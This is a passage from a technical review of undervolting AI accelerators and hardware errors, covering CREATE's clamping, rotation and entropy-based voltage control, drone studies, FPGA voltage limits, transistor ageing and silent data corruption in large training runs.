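The simplest technique in *CREATE* relies on the range of an accelerator's results being known in advance. The accelerator scales each sum back to 8 bits with a factor chosen beforehand, so a correct sum should never exceed 127 times that factor. A comparator at the bottom of each column checks every finished sum and replaces any value outside the range with zero.

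In the neuron used earlier, a late carry turned a sum of 70 into −65,466. If the accelerator divides by 16, the largest valid sum is 127 × 16 = 2,032, so the comparator replaces −65,466 with 0. The 8-bit result is 0 instead of the correct 4. The comparators add 0.08% to the chip's area and 0.10% to its power. *ApproxABFT* also writes zeros over suspect entries, but it needs checksums to find them.

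At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, clamping raised the planner's success rate from 0% to 85% at making a wooden pickaxe and from 0% to 83% at making a stone one. It also raised the controller's success rate by up to 73 percentage points on the wooden pickaxe at an error rate of 5 × 10⁻³.

Smaller errors still get through. For example, if a flip of the bit worth 1,024 turns 70 into 1,094, the value stays within the valid range and the 8-bit result is 68 instead of 4. The planner's outliers make this worse because the range has to be wide enough to include them.

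### Rotating the planner's weights

The second technique spreads each outlier over many entries so that the valid range can be narrower. It multiplies the hidden state by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. The smallest one is:

H = (1/√2) × [1, 1; 1, −1]

Multiplying the two-entry hidden state [10, 0] by H gives [7.07, 7.07]. The largest value falls from 10 to 7.07, but the vector's length is still 10, because 7.07² + 7.07² ≈ 100. Multiplying by H again restores [10, 0]. A wrong value of 9 would pass the check in the original vector, where valid values reach 10, but the comparator would catch it in the rotated vector, where no valid value exceeds 7.07. With 4,096 entries, a single outlier shrinks to 1/64 of its size.

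The chip doesn't have to carry out the rotation, because Xie and colleagues build it into the weights before loading the model. They multiply the weights of the fragile layers, O and Down, by H, and the weights of the layers that read the hidden state by the transpose of H, which cancels the rotation. The divisor in RMSNorm depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, so the model's output stays the same. The method needs no retraining. A rotation changes the mean that LayerNorm subtracts, so a model such as OPT would need a further adjustment.

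With both clamping and rotation, the success rate on the stone pickaxe task was 90.4% at an error rate of 10⁻⁶ and 85.6% at 10⁻², where about one sum in five contains a wrong bit.

### Choosing the voltage from the next action

For the controller, Xie and colleagues change the voltage while the agent works. They needed a signal for how critical a step is, and chose the entropy of the controller's output:

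H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the controller assigns to action *i*. If four actions each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. High entropy means many actions seem acceptable, as when the agent is looking for trees, so the chip can use a lower voltage. Low entropy means the controller assigns most of the probability to one action, as when the agent is chopping.

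The chip needs the entropy before the controller runs, and an undervolted controller could get it wrong. So a separate network with about 55,000 weights, running at the full 0.9 V, predicts the entropy from the screen image and the subtask. Xie and colleagues trained this network on more than 250,000 images with entropies from error-free runs. Its predictions explain 92% of the variation in the true values, and it performs less than 0.1% as many operations as the controller.

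A regulator on the chip then sets the voltage between 0.6 and 0.9 V in 10-millivolt increments. In simulation, it crosses the whole range in at most 540 nanoseconds, more than 100,000 times as fast as the 2006 Razor chip. The agent updates the voltage every five steps. Updating it every 10 or 20 steps lowered the success rate, presumably because the agent had started something delicate before the next update.

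Xie and colleagues tried more than 100 rules for turning entropy into voltage. The best one used 7.3% less voltage on average than a constant setting with the same success rate, or 14% less energy by the square law. With clamping, the reduction in voltage was 11.2% for the wooden pickaxe and 13.2% for the stone one.

Entropy is an imperfect signal because it measures how sure the controller is, not how serious a mistake would be. A controller in an unfamiliar situation may be unsure what to do just when a wrong move would do damage. A robot near a person or a staircase would probably need a rule that also accounts for its surroundings.

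The gain from adapting to each moment was also modest in *ActTune*, which chooses the numerical precision and the GPU's clock and power limit before each call to the robot model. On one model, adapting the GPU settings saved 26.4% of the energy, compared with 22.25% for the best fixed setting. Adapting the precision raised success by 1.2 to 1.4 points over a fixed configuration.

### What CREATE saves

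The table shows the arithmetic energy of each version at the lowest voltage that kept the success rate, as compared with its energy at 0.9 V. The figures are averages over eight Minecraft tasks. The last column gives the constant voltage that would save the same energy, assuming energy scales with the square of voltage.

| Techniques | Compute energy saved | Equivalent voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | 11.1% | 0.85 V |
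| Clamping and rotation | 29.9% | 0.75 V |
| Clamping, rotation and entropy-based voltage | 40.6% | 0.69 V |

Rotation appears to contribute the most, but this probably depends on how the versions were compared. One plan takes as many operations as 52 controller steps, so in a task of 1,000 steps the planner accounts for only about 5% of the operations, and lowering its voltage alone could not save 18.8% of the total. The planner and the controller probably shared one voltage in the first two versions, and the fragile planner kept that voltage high. If so, a chip could skip rotation, run the planner at the full 0.9 V and undervolt only the controller. The controller techniques saved 39.3% on average in the cross-platform tests, so this simpler design would save about 37%.

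On the other robot models, the planner techniques saved 50.7% of compute energy on average. The whole chip saves less because memory accesses stay at full voltage. Arithmetic uses 62% to 67% of the chip's energy for the planners and 78% to 79% for the controllers, so the whole chip saves 29.5% to 35.9% on planners and 31.8% to 37.3% on controllers.

Xie and colleagues estimate that a robot's battery would last 15% to 30% longer. If the chip uses half of the robot's power, the chip savings would make the battery last 17% to 23% longer. For a 30% gain, the chip would have to use more than 60% of the power. They cite a four-legged robot whose computers use over half of its power, but many robots use far more of their power for motors.

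All of these figures come from simulation or estimates. Xie and colleagues designed the chip down to its layout in a 22-nanometre process but didn't fabricate it. They derived error rates from a timing analysis, injected the errors in software, and calculated the energy from simulated voltages and published memory specifications. The robots and the game character were also simulated. Tests on physical robots are rare. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a real robot succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with 100 randomly flipped weight bits and in 14 of 20 with none. However, 100 flips are a tiny share of the billions of bits in such a model.

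The regulator may also reduce the saving. It is a low-dropout regulator, which lowers the voltage by turning the difference into heat. If its input stays at 0.9 V, the energy drawn from the battery falls in proportion to the voltage instead of its square, so running at 0.69 V saves 23%. The reported saving of 40.6% would then require an average of 0.53 V, which is below the regulator's minimum, so that figure appears to leave out this heat. A slower converter that lowered the regulator's input could recover some of the loss.

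*CREATE* used 35.0% less energy than the best older method on the wooden pickaxe task and 33.8% less on the stone one. The older methods included running every calculation twice, checksums with recomputation, and ThUnderVolt's method of dropping products. At low voltage, ThUnderVolt's method dropped so many products that the agent needed more steps and used more energy.

### Slowing the clock instead

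The comparison doesn't include slowing the clock to avoid errors. The simulated controller takes 0.94 milliseconds per step, and the game needs a new action only every 33 milliseconds. By the delay law with the illustrative values used earlier, lowering the voltage to 0.69 V would slow the gates by about a third, so the controller could finish without errors in about 1.3 milliseconds. Leakage would use somewhat more energy because each step takes longer, but the chip would need no clamping, rotation or entropy prediction for its controller.

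Current robots have much less time to spare. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured four robot models, which took 304 to 2,603 milliseconds per inference on the Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots. Undervolting without slowing the clock is more attractive on such a machine, because slower inference leaves the robot acting on older images.

Lowering the GPU's clock without causing errors saved 24% to 32% of the energy on the Orin, but only 1% to 4% on the newer Jetson Thor. Jung and colleagues also tried a different clock frequency for each phase of the computation. This saved time and energy when they tested the phases separately, but over a complete run the overhead of switching could cancel the savings. The regulator in *CREATE* would avoid most of that overhead if it worked as fast on a real chip as in simulation.

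### Drones

Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2024) argue in *MulBERRY* that undervolting a drone's processor helps a great deal, even though on one commercial drone the processor uses only 5% of the power and the rotors use the other 95%. A cooler processor needs a smaller heatsink, which makes the drone lighter. The lighter drone can accelerate faster and fly safely at a higher speed, so it spends less time in the air.

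In MulBERRY, Wan and colleagues undervolt the memory that holds the weights of each drone's navigation network. They train the networks with random bit flips, much as RandBET does, and then continue training on the undervolted chips so that each network adapts to the faulty cells in its own chip. In simulated flights with four drones, using error rates measured on 14-nanometre memory chips, the energy per flight fell from 75.8 joules at 1 V to 61.4 joules at 0.70 of Vmin, a saving of 19%. The drones completed 22% more missions per charge. With only the initial training, the best voltage was 0.77 of Vmin and the saving was 11.8%.

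Nearly all of this saving depends on how the heatsink and the flight are modeled. At 0.70 of Vmin the processor uses about a quarter of the energy it uses at 1 V, which directly saves less than 4% of the drone's power. The other 15 percentage points come from lower weight and higher speed.

MulBERRY also varies the voltage over time, but on a schedule rather than by how critical each step is. While the drones are learning, they take turns running at full voltage. Their small heatsinks couldn't keep the chips cool if all of them ran at full voltage at once, and the shared model wouldn't learn if they all ran at low voltage.

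Continuing to train on the drone also uses energy. In *BERRY* (2023), an earlier version for a single drone, 6,000 training steps at 0.70 of Vmin used 2,711 joules and lowered the energy per flight from 265.5 to 255.1 joules. The drone would need about 260 flights, which would use more than five full batteries, to save as much energy as the training used.

Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *FortiSky*, report cutting processing energy by a factor of 3.73 and flight energy by 14.6% at 0.74 of Vmin, also in simulation. Without special training, the drones' success rate fell to 80% at 0.76 of Vmin, and they took detours that used more energy, much like the extra steps in Minecraft. The saving was 15.2% where obstacles were sparse and 10.1% where they were dense.

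Most of the processing energy saving comes from lowering the voltage to Vmin, where the memory still makes no errors. The savings factors in all three drone papers fit 2.04 divided by the square of the voltage relative to Vmin. At Vmin, the processor would therefore use 2.04 times less energy than at 1 V, which accounts for 51 of the 73 percentage points that FortiSky saves.

On the smallest drones, reducing the AI board's power use directly saves little energy. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) measured a palm-sized drone whose AI board, including its camera and memory, never used more than 1.64% of the total power. A board that used no energy would extend the flight by less than 2%, unless it also made the drone lighter.

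## Do real chips fail the way the simulations assume?

The drone and robot savings, like nearly all those for language and diffusion models, depend on errors that researchers added in software. Most of these studies follow three steps:

1. Engineers simulate the circuit's gates at a lowered voltage and record which output bits would arrive late.
2. They reduce the result to a bit error rate for each voltage, sometimes with a separate rate for each bit position.
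3. A program runs the network on an ordinary computer, flips each bit at random with that probability, and measures how much the answers change.

Studies of memory, such as the drone papers, can replace the first step with fault rates measured on real chips.

Researchers use random flips because more faithful simulations are very slow. Simulating the gates of *GAVINA*, an accelerator design from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, takes about two hours for one small photograph run through ResNet-18, a modest image network. At that rate, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than two years. According to *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023), hardware simulation is more precise but impractical for large test campaigns on models with over 10 million weights. *MRFI* (2023) adds that a detailed simulation may apply only to the hardware it describes.

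The shortcut leaves out several things:

- An average error rate hides the effect of the data on which signals are late.
- Independent flips never cluster, but one slow path can spoil several bits of a number, or many numbers at once.
- The program flips only the network's numbers. Low voltage can also corrupt control logic, such as the counter that tells a processor which instruction comes next. Random-flip simulations "cannot reproduce control-flow corruption", according to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026).
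- A simulated network always finishes its calculation, whereas a real chip can hang.

### Errors that depend on the data

The accelerator in *GAVINA* multiplies numbers one pair of bits at a time, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 4-bit input takes 16 cycles. In each cycle, every element of the array counts how many of 576 one-bit products equal 1. Later circuits scale each count by the importance of its bit pair and add the results. The chip can therefore compute the important bit pairs at 0.55 V, where the array makes no errors, and the rest at 0.35 V.

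The designers of the 12-nanometre array simulated it gate by gate and found that high bits fail more often than low ones. The exact value of the count also matters, with more errors near some powers of two, probably because many bits change together there. Going from 255 to 256, for example, changes nine bits. The previous count matters because it determines which bits have to switch. When one bit is wrong, its neighbours are more likely to be wrong too.

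The designers put these dependencies into a table of probabilities and drew random errors from it. This took 0.2 seconds per image, about 36,000 times faster than simulating the gates. On average, the table's error measure was within 8% of the gate-level one. On 30 images, the two methods gave very similar accuracy, though the table slightly overestimated the damage. Using the table, the designers found settings that raised ResNet-18's energy efficiency by up to 20% with negligible accuracy loss.

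This is a simulation of an unbuilt chip, and the table assumes that every element of the array fails in the same way. But on the FPGA in *VeSGA*, the first errors appeared in only one of six processing units, in one group of 64 of its 512 parallel lanes. The design software had already listed that block among the slowest.

Random flips also can't represent metastability, the undecided flip-flop state that the Razor chips had to detect. At 100 MHz, a single unprotected flip-flop on the Barcelona design's 12-nanometre process would fail this way about once every microsecond. The undecided signal could cause errors in the control logic, even though that logic runs at a safe voltage. The designers added synchronisers, pairs of flip-flops that give the signal time to settle, and calculated that failures would then be more than 10⁷⁰ years apart.

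### Errors that come in groups

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues, most of whom worked at NVIDIA, studied how errors spread inside a data-centre GPU. They used a gate-level model of a production GPU, cut down to two processor cores. They fixed one signal at a time permanently to 0 or 1, ran 63 short test programs, and compared the output with that of a healthy chip. This took more than three million simulator hours.

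About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption, and another 28,000 hung or triggered an error report. Of the 600 million wrong values in the silent cases, 51% were zeros, 48% had some flipped bits, and 1% were infinities or "not a number", special values that software checks can catch. Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had only one flipped bit. The wrong values appeared at regular intervals in memory because the GPU handles threads in groups of 32 and one faulty circuit serves several threads.

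Tung and colleagues modelled permanent defects, whereas undervolting makes signals late only in some cycles. They argue that the error patterns depend mainly on how the logic is wired, so small delay defects would produce similar ones. That is plausible for the number of wrong bits per value, but less so for the zeros in the output. Many of those zeros appeared because faults in control logic stopped a calculation and the test programs had already filled the output memory with zeros. In a real program, the memory would probably hold old data instead.

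Clustering can sometimes make undervolting look better. In the earlier checksum example, one wrong bit in a million made 88% of the matrix products faulty, and repeating them raised the energy to 152% of nominal. If the same number of wrong bits came in groups of 64, only about 3% of the products would be faulty, and the energy would be about 67% of nominal. But a method that uses checksums to repair a single wrong value would do much worse with clustered errors, because each faulty product would have dozens of wrong bits.

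### Low-order errors on a real GPU

In simulated arrays, late carries mostly damage the high bits. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, found almost the opposite on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. They multiplied the same two arrays of numbers a billion times, first at the normal voltage and then at the card's lowest stable voltage, and compared the results bit by bit.

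The results were 32-bit floating-point numbers. Nearly all the flips were in the 23 fraction bits, mostly the lower ones. A flip in the lower half of the fraction changes a number by at most about 0.02%. Trained networks classified images almost as accurately at the low voltage as at the normal one.

Tung and colleagues also found that flips were rarer in the higher bits and rarest in the exponent, which needs simpler circuits than the fraction. If undervolted GPUs behave like this, software that flips all bits with equal probability exaggerates the harm to models that use floating-point numbers, since flips in the top exponent bit were among the most damaging in the language-model experiments.

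The result doesn't necessarily carry over to accelerators that add up integers. Their running totals change sign, which forces long carries, whereas the test on the RTX 3090 consisted of multiplications. The fabricated Razor chip DNN ENGINE behaved more like the simulations. Without its protective measures, it could tolerate fewer than one late word in a million, so late bits must have done serious damage. The RTX 3090's voltage was also lowered only as far as it could go without crashing, so the test may have captured just the first and mildest errors, while many simulated arrays run much further past their safe limit.

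### Does training at low voltage make a network more robust?

Omidi and colleagues also claim that the errors could help protect networks against adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Adding random noise during training can make a network harder to fool, and they suggested that low-voltage errors could supply that noise with no extra work.

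They trained three small image networks, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained each network twice from the same initial weights and random seed, once at the normal 1.031 V and once at the lowest voltage at which training reliably finished. They then repeated both runs with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it.

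After training, all the networks were tested at normal voltage. The attack changed each image in 100 small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, with a fixed limit on the total change. The networks trained at low voltage were more accurate under attack in every combination of network, dataset and training method. The gap grew as the attacks became stronger, but it was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks. Omidi and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to deeper networks absorbing more of the small errors.

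The consistency of the result is some evidence for the claim, but they report no repeated runs with different seeds. Even tiny differences in arithmetic make two training runs drift apart, so part of each gap could be chance. They also didn't compare the errors with noise of the same size added in software.

The small size of the errors is another reason for doubt. The common 16-bit format BF16 rounds numbers by up to 0.4%, well above the 0.02% that a flip in the lower half of the fraction can cause. If errors that small made networks more robust, training in BF16 presumably would too. The few flips in higher bits might account for the effect instead. The experiment used one GPU and no language models. The benefit was smallest on the deepest network, so it may not extend to large ones.

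The power savings are also uncertain. The clock stayed at 1,980 MHz, and Omidi and colleagues describe no power measurement.

| Network | Low voltage | Reported power saving | Saving by the square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet and MobileNetV3 | 0.806 V | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| VGG-6 | 0.837 V | 33.9% | 34.1% |

The match is so close that the savings were probably calculated from the voltages. They may still be roughly right for the processor itself. Rinkinen and colleagues measured a 22.5% drop in power on an undervolted AMD card, close to the 24.3% expected from the square law. But the RTX 3090 also has 24 GB of memory, and lowering the core voltage doesn't reduce the memory's power use.

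### How soon the chip crashes

Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, lowered the voltage of three identical FPGA boards running five image networks. On average, accuracy stayed the same from the nominal 850 mV down to 570 mV, a guardband of 33%. They cite guardbands of 12% to 35% for processors, GPUs and memory chips. Below 570 mV accuracy fell quickly, and at 540 mV the boards stopped responding.

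*Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020) describes a similar experiment on older boards, lowering only the voltage of the on-chip memory. The memory held a small fully connected network, and a few faults appeared before its accuracy changed. The table lists the best and worst of these boards beside the average from Salami and colleagues.

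| Board and supply | Nominal | Accuracy starts to fall | Crash | Wrong memory bits at the crash voltage | Accuracy at the crash voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU102, logic | 850 mV | 570 mV | 540 mV | – | No better than chance |
| VC707, memory | 1,000 mV | 590 mV | 540 mV | 0.03% | Down 3.46% |
| KC705, memory | 1,000 mV | 560 mV | 540 mV | 0.004% | Down 0.28% |

Accuracy starts to fall at a voltage only 4% to 9% above the crash voltage. In the ThUnderVolt simulation, errors begin at 0.9 of the nominal voltage, and the array keeps working down to 0.65, which is 28% lower. DNN ENGINE, which was built to tolerate errors, lost accuracy at a voltage about 7% below the point of its first timing violations, so its range was also narrow.

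Networks trained to tolerate bit flips can also handle far more memory faults than some undervolted FPGA boards produce before they crash. Stutz and colleagues trained networks that work with 1% of their weight bits wrong. The highest rate that *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) gives for an undervolted FPGA memory is 652 faults per megabit, or 0.06%, at the voltage where the board crashed.

One reason is that the arithmetic on the ZCU102 shares its supply with the rest of the logic, so lowering the voltage can make the control circuits fail too. Rinkinen and colleagues found a wider gap on their AMD card, where the multiplications failed first, then the non-linear steps, and the control logic last. They suggest giving the control logic a slightly higher voltage to guarantee this order, much as the Barcelona design does.

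The random-flip model in *VeSGA* had predicted that the accelerator, which decides by majority vote, would keep nearly all its accuracy with one bit in ten wrong. Its program is not a neural network but a classifier of graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The results stayed exact at 0.65 V until the designers raised the clock speed above the normal 187.5 MHz:

- At 214 MHz, a few results were wrong but accuracy was unchanged.
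- At 230 MHz, one processing unit corrupted most of its results. Accuracy stayed within the normal range on five of the six datasets, and the chip hung on the sixth.
- At 250 MHz, the chip hung on all of them, and only reloading its design brought it back.

The arithmetic degraded gradually, as the model predicted. But the model covered only wrong bits in the data, so it could not predict that raising the clock speed 7% past the point of the first errors would hang the chip.

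### Savings on real boards

On the ZCU102, removing the guardband made the accelerator 2.6 times as efficient, measured in operations per second per watt. Lowering the voltage from 570 to 540 mV added another 43%, but at 540 mV the networks were no more accurate than chance. Salami and colleagues avoided the errors at 540 mV by lowering the clock from 333 to 200 MHz, which reduced the extra gain to 25% and made the chip 30% slower.

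The 2.6-fold and 43% gains are both larger than the square law predicts. Lowering the voltage from 850 to 570 mV should make the chip 2.2 times as efficient, and lowering it from 570 to 540 mV should add about 11%. The cause of the difference is unclear, but a formula for dynamic energy alone may understate the savings on some hardware.

The lowest safe voltage also varied by 31 mV across the three supposedly identical boards, about as much as the whole range from the first loss of accuracy to a crash. A voltage that caused no errors on the best board could therefore hang the worst one.

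The voltage limits also depend on the program and the temperature. The ZCU102 crashed at 555 mV instead of 540 mV when it ran a network with its less useful weights removed. On the AMD card, the first errors appeared at 835 mV with VGG-16 but at 812 mV with the much smaller LeNet, at the same clock speed. Salami and colleagues varied the chip temperature from 34 to 52 °C and found that, once errors had begun, accuracy was higher at the warm end. Heat makes transistors faster at voltages close to their threshold. The 2006 Razor processors instead needed extra voltage when hot, so a margin chosen for one chip may protect against the wrong temperature extreme on another.

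Changing the voltage is also slower on existing boards than in some simulations. *VolTune* measured 2.3 milliseconds for a complete voltage change through the external power controller on an FPGA board. The on-chip regulator simulated for *CREATE* takes at most 540 nanoseconds, and ThUnderVolt's layer-by-layer voltages would need a similarly fast regulator.

### Does any commercial accelerator accept errors?

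No company appears to sell an accelerator designed to save energy by allowing arithmetic errors. A manufacturer could do so without announcing it, but public descriptions of low-voltage AI chips are about running them without errors.

The clearest recent example is Etched, an American company that makes chips for running large models. In its June 2026 announcement, *Frontier Inference Clusters*, Etched says that its chip's arithmetic blocks run at under half the voltage of most AI chips. By the square law, each operation would use less than a quarter of the dynamic energy. The company says it aims to prevent overheating, which often forces other chips to run at less than half their peak speed for long periods. It credits new arithmetic arrays and circuit techniques, and changes to scheduling, power delivery and cooling. The announcement doesn't mention timing errors or any tolerance for them.

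A chip can run without errors at near-threshold voltages if its designers plan for the slower gates from the start. Synopsys' *Designing Edge AI SoCs at Near-Threshold*, a guide from a company that sells chip-design software and ready-made circuits, recommends detailed timing models for low voltages, extra noise checks and a separate supply for the memory. These measures reduce the probability of an error.

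The Z1 chip from Extropic, a start-up, runs below the threshold voltage, where transistors behave randomly. Each of its basic elements is a bit that fluctuates between 0 and 1. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes networks similar to language models whose results come from averages over many such fluctuations. The company reports more than 100 times the energy efficiency of a GPU. The chip uses randomness to compute, so it isn't an example of ordinary matrix arithmetic that tolerates errors.

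Errors may be easier to accept on the links between chips than in their arithmetic. On one FPGA's high-speed serial link, *VolTune* cut the power drawn from the link's supply by about 29% while allowing up to one wrong bit in a million. This was also a research prototype.

*GAVINA* attributes the lack of adoption of undervolting to the "very high error rate". The paper's own results suggest another reason, since using fewer bits improves efficiency far more. On its chip, going from 8-bit to 2-bit numbers at the safe voltage makes each operation about 13 times as efficient, while undervolting at most doubles the efficiency. Low precision reduces accuracy, but it gives the same result every time and on every chip, so a manufacturer can test it once.

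## When does the tolerance break down?

A manufacturer can't test an undervolted chip once and rely on the result, because the error rate changes with the chip's age, its temperature and the load on its power supply. A network might tolerate one wrong bit in a million, for example, but an operator can only set the voltage, and a small change in voltage can greatly change the error rate. On the 2006 Razor chips, errors became ten times as common for every 24-millivolt drop. At that rate, a supply dip of 50 millivolts would multiply errors by about 120. On the Zaragoza memory, where a 16-millivolt drop had the same effect, the dip would multiply them by over 1,000.

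### Differences between chips and conditions

If errors increase as steeply with falling voltage as they did in Razor, the 31-millivolt spread between the FPGA boards that Salami and colleagues tested would mean roughly a 20-fold difference in error rate at the same voltage. Temperature and sudden drops in supply voltage also change the error rate, as tests on those boards and the 16-nanometre Harvard chip showed.

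The program also matters, and neural networks seem to be an unfavourable case. Of the ten programs Li and colleagues analysed, a convolution and an image network had the smallest estimated speed-ups, at about 12% each, while a sorting program could run 65% faster. Neural-network data probably use the slow paths more often, which leaves less spare time before errors begin.

### Ageing and the voltage that speeds it up

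Transistors age in two main ways. In bias temperature instability, the electric field traps charge in the insulating layer under a transistor's gate while the transistor is on, and part of this charge escapes when it turns off. In hot carrier injection, a few fast-moving charge carriers can enter the insulator each time the transistor switches, causing damage that doesn't recover. Both raise the threshold voltage, which slows the logic gates.

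A chip can compensate for aging by raising its supply voltage, a technique called adaptive voltage scaling. Sensors monitor the slowest paths, and when a signal no longer arrives in time, a controller raises the voltage by a small step. But a higher voltage also traps charge faster, so the next step comes sooner than it otherwise would.

In their ageing study, Xie and colleagues simulated ten years of this process for a 256 × 256 array in 14-nanometre technology, using 10-millivolt steps.

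| After ten simulated years | Supply stays at 0.90 V | Supply rises whenever a signal is late |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.90 V | 1.02 V |
| Rise in threshold, p-type transistors | 73 mV | 105 mV |
| Rise in threshold, n-type transistors | 46 mV | 85 mV |

An array that must not make errors can't simply stay at 0.90 V. A threshold rise of 60 millivolts slows a gate by about 15%, according to the delay law with the illustrative values used earlier, and this array starts with only 3.6% of its clock period to spare.

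Xie and colleagues delayed the voltage increases by letting some signals arrive late. For each kind of matrix product in LLaMA-3-8B, they injected errors to find the highest bit error rate that lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. They measured accuracy on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. They then calculated how much the array could slow down before reaching that error rate, and raised the voltage only at that point. In the table, SV is the product that averages the values using the softmax weights.

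| Matrix product | Voltage after ten years | Average lifetime power saved |
|---|---|---|
| Q, V, QKᵀ, SV, Gate, Up | 0.90 V | 17.0% |
| K | 0.94 V | 14.3% |
| Down | 0.99 V | 7.8% |
| O | 1.01 V | 3.1% |

The average saving is 14.0% compared with an array that raises its voltage for every late signal. For six of the nine products, the array never reached its error limit in ten years. O and Down, the parts that feed into normalisation, again allow the least.

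These figures seem to treat each product as if the array computed nothing else for ten years. A real array runs all nine on the same transistors. If they share one voltage, it has to be the voltage O needs, and the saving is closer to 3%. An array that could change its voltage for each layer would save more, but the voltage increases for O would still age the transistors that the other layers use. The simulation also assumes an ambient temperature of 25 °C. Data-centre chips run much hotter, and heat speeds up ageing.

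Some GPUs start to fail with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs that produced wrong results at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Tests before installation caught 25% of them. Another 25% failed in their first two months, 10% more within six months, and 40% only after about a year. Once a GPU had started to make errors, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits.

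This is a problem for any design that measures a chip once and then keeps its voltages fixed, as ThUnderVolt does for each layer. The measurement goes out of date, and the chip has to repeat it or keep counting its errors. MATIC uses canary cells to do this for memory.

### Defects that nobody planned for

Data-centre operators use the term "silent data corruption" for a wrong result that the hardware doesn't report. It differs from the errors of an undervolted chip because nobody chose its rate and it usually comes from one damaged circuit that keeps failing in the same way.

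Google and Facebook (now Meta) have both described processors that passed their factory tests and later got certain calculations wrong. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported a few such cores for every several thousand machines at Google. One core made an encryption error that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, so the mistake showed up only when another machine tried to read it. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that computed the size of some files as zero. The software therefore skipped those files, and a database lost their contents.

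Meta (2025) estimates that about one device in a thousand is faulty, compared with one in a million for the older problem of stray bit flips. It attributes the increase to denser chips and says the faults depend on voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age. If voltage is one of the triggers, undervolting would probably cause more chips with weak circuits to fail.

The faults are hard to find because they depend on the data. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that got matrix products wrong. Three made errors in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic on the general-purpose cores and two in 8-bit integer arithmetic, but none did in the 16-bit formats. One GPU failed only when the numbers were within certain ranges. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs at ByteDance.

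A defect also tends to cause errors in the same few places. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one fault to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit in a GPU. The wrong values appeared at regular intervals in the output, usually four in a row. Training with random bit flips prepares a network for errors scattered evenly over all its weights, so it may not help much when errors keep hitting the same few positions of a result.

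### One wrong value in a training run

Large training runs are the most vulnerable to these errors, because they use thousands of GPUs for weeks and an error on one GPU spreads to the rest. Each GPU uses its own share of the data to compute gradients, which determine how each weight should change. The GPUs then average their gradients and all apply the same update to their copies of the model.

Averaging gradients across GPUs doesn't necessarily remove a large error. In the BF16 format, flipping the exponent bit worth 16 from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. If one of 16,000 GPUs sends a gradient with this error, and the correct gradients are all of similar size, the average is still about five times what it should be.

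The rates at different companies are roughly consistent:

- Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks.
- Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, which used up to 16,000 GPUs. That is about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.
- Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million. A run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

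Meta's figure covers only errors that stopped the run, so the true rate was probably higher. At ByteDance, only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a "not a number" value, which spreads to everything computed from it. All 18 incidents came from 13 faulty GPUs and recurred on the same devices.

Finding a faulty machine can take longer than the interruption it causes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days.

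In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such errors by training the same model on a healthy server and on each of 15 servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service for silent errors. Healthy servers always gave identical results, so any difference came from the fault. On the worst server, almost 3% of the values output by the attention layers were wrong, but the gradients were off by at most 5.1%.

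When a model was trained from scratch, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) looked the same on every server, but the weights drifted away from the healthy ones. The weights on most servers drifted at a similar speed despite very different error rates, so the errors seem mainly to have pushed training onto a different path, much as a change of random seed would.

Fine-tuning, in which an existing model learns a specific task, went wrong more often. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the loss spiked midway through training on two servers and then recovered. On a third server, the loss spiked near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the model trained on a healthy server got 91% right. In this experiment, the timing of a spike mattered more than how often the server made errors. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*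 likewise reports that on real faulty hardware the harm depended strongly on how stable the training was.

### Errors that fade and errors that stay

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, tested which errors during training have lasting effects. They trained two small models, with 124 million and 135 million weights, and in 1% of the steps flipped four bits in each of 100,000 values. They compared the largest change in the loss during training with the change that remained at the end.

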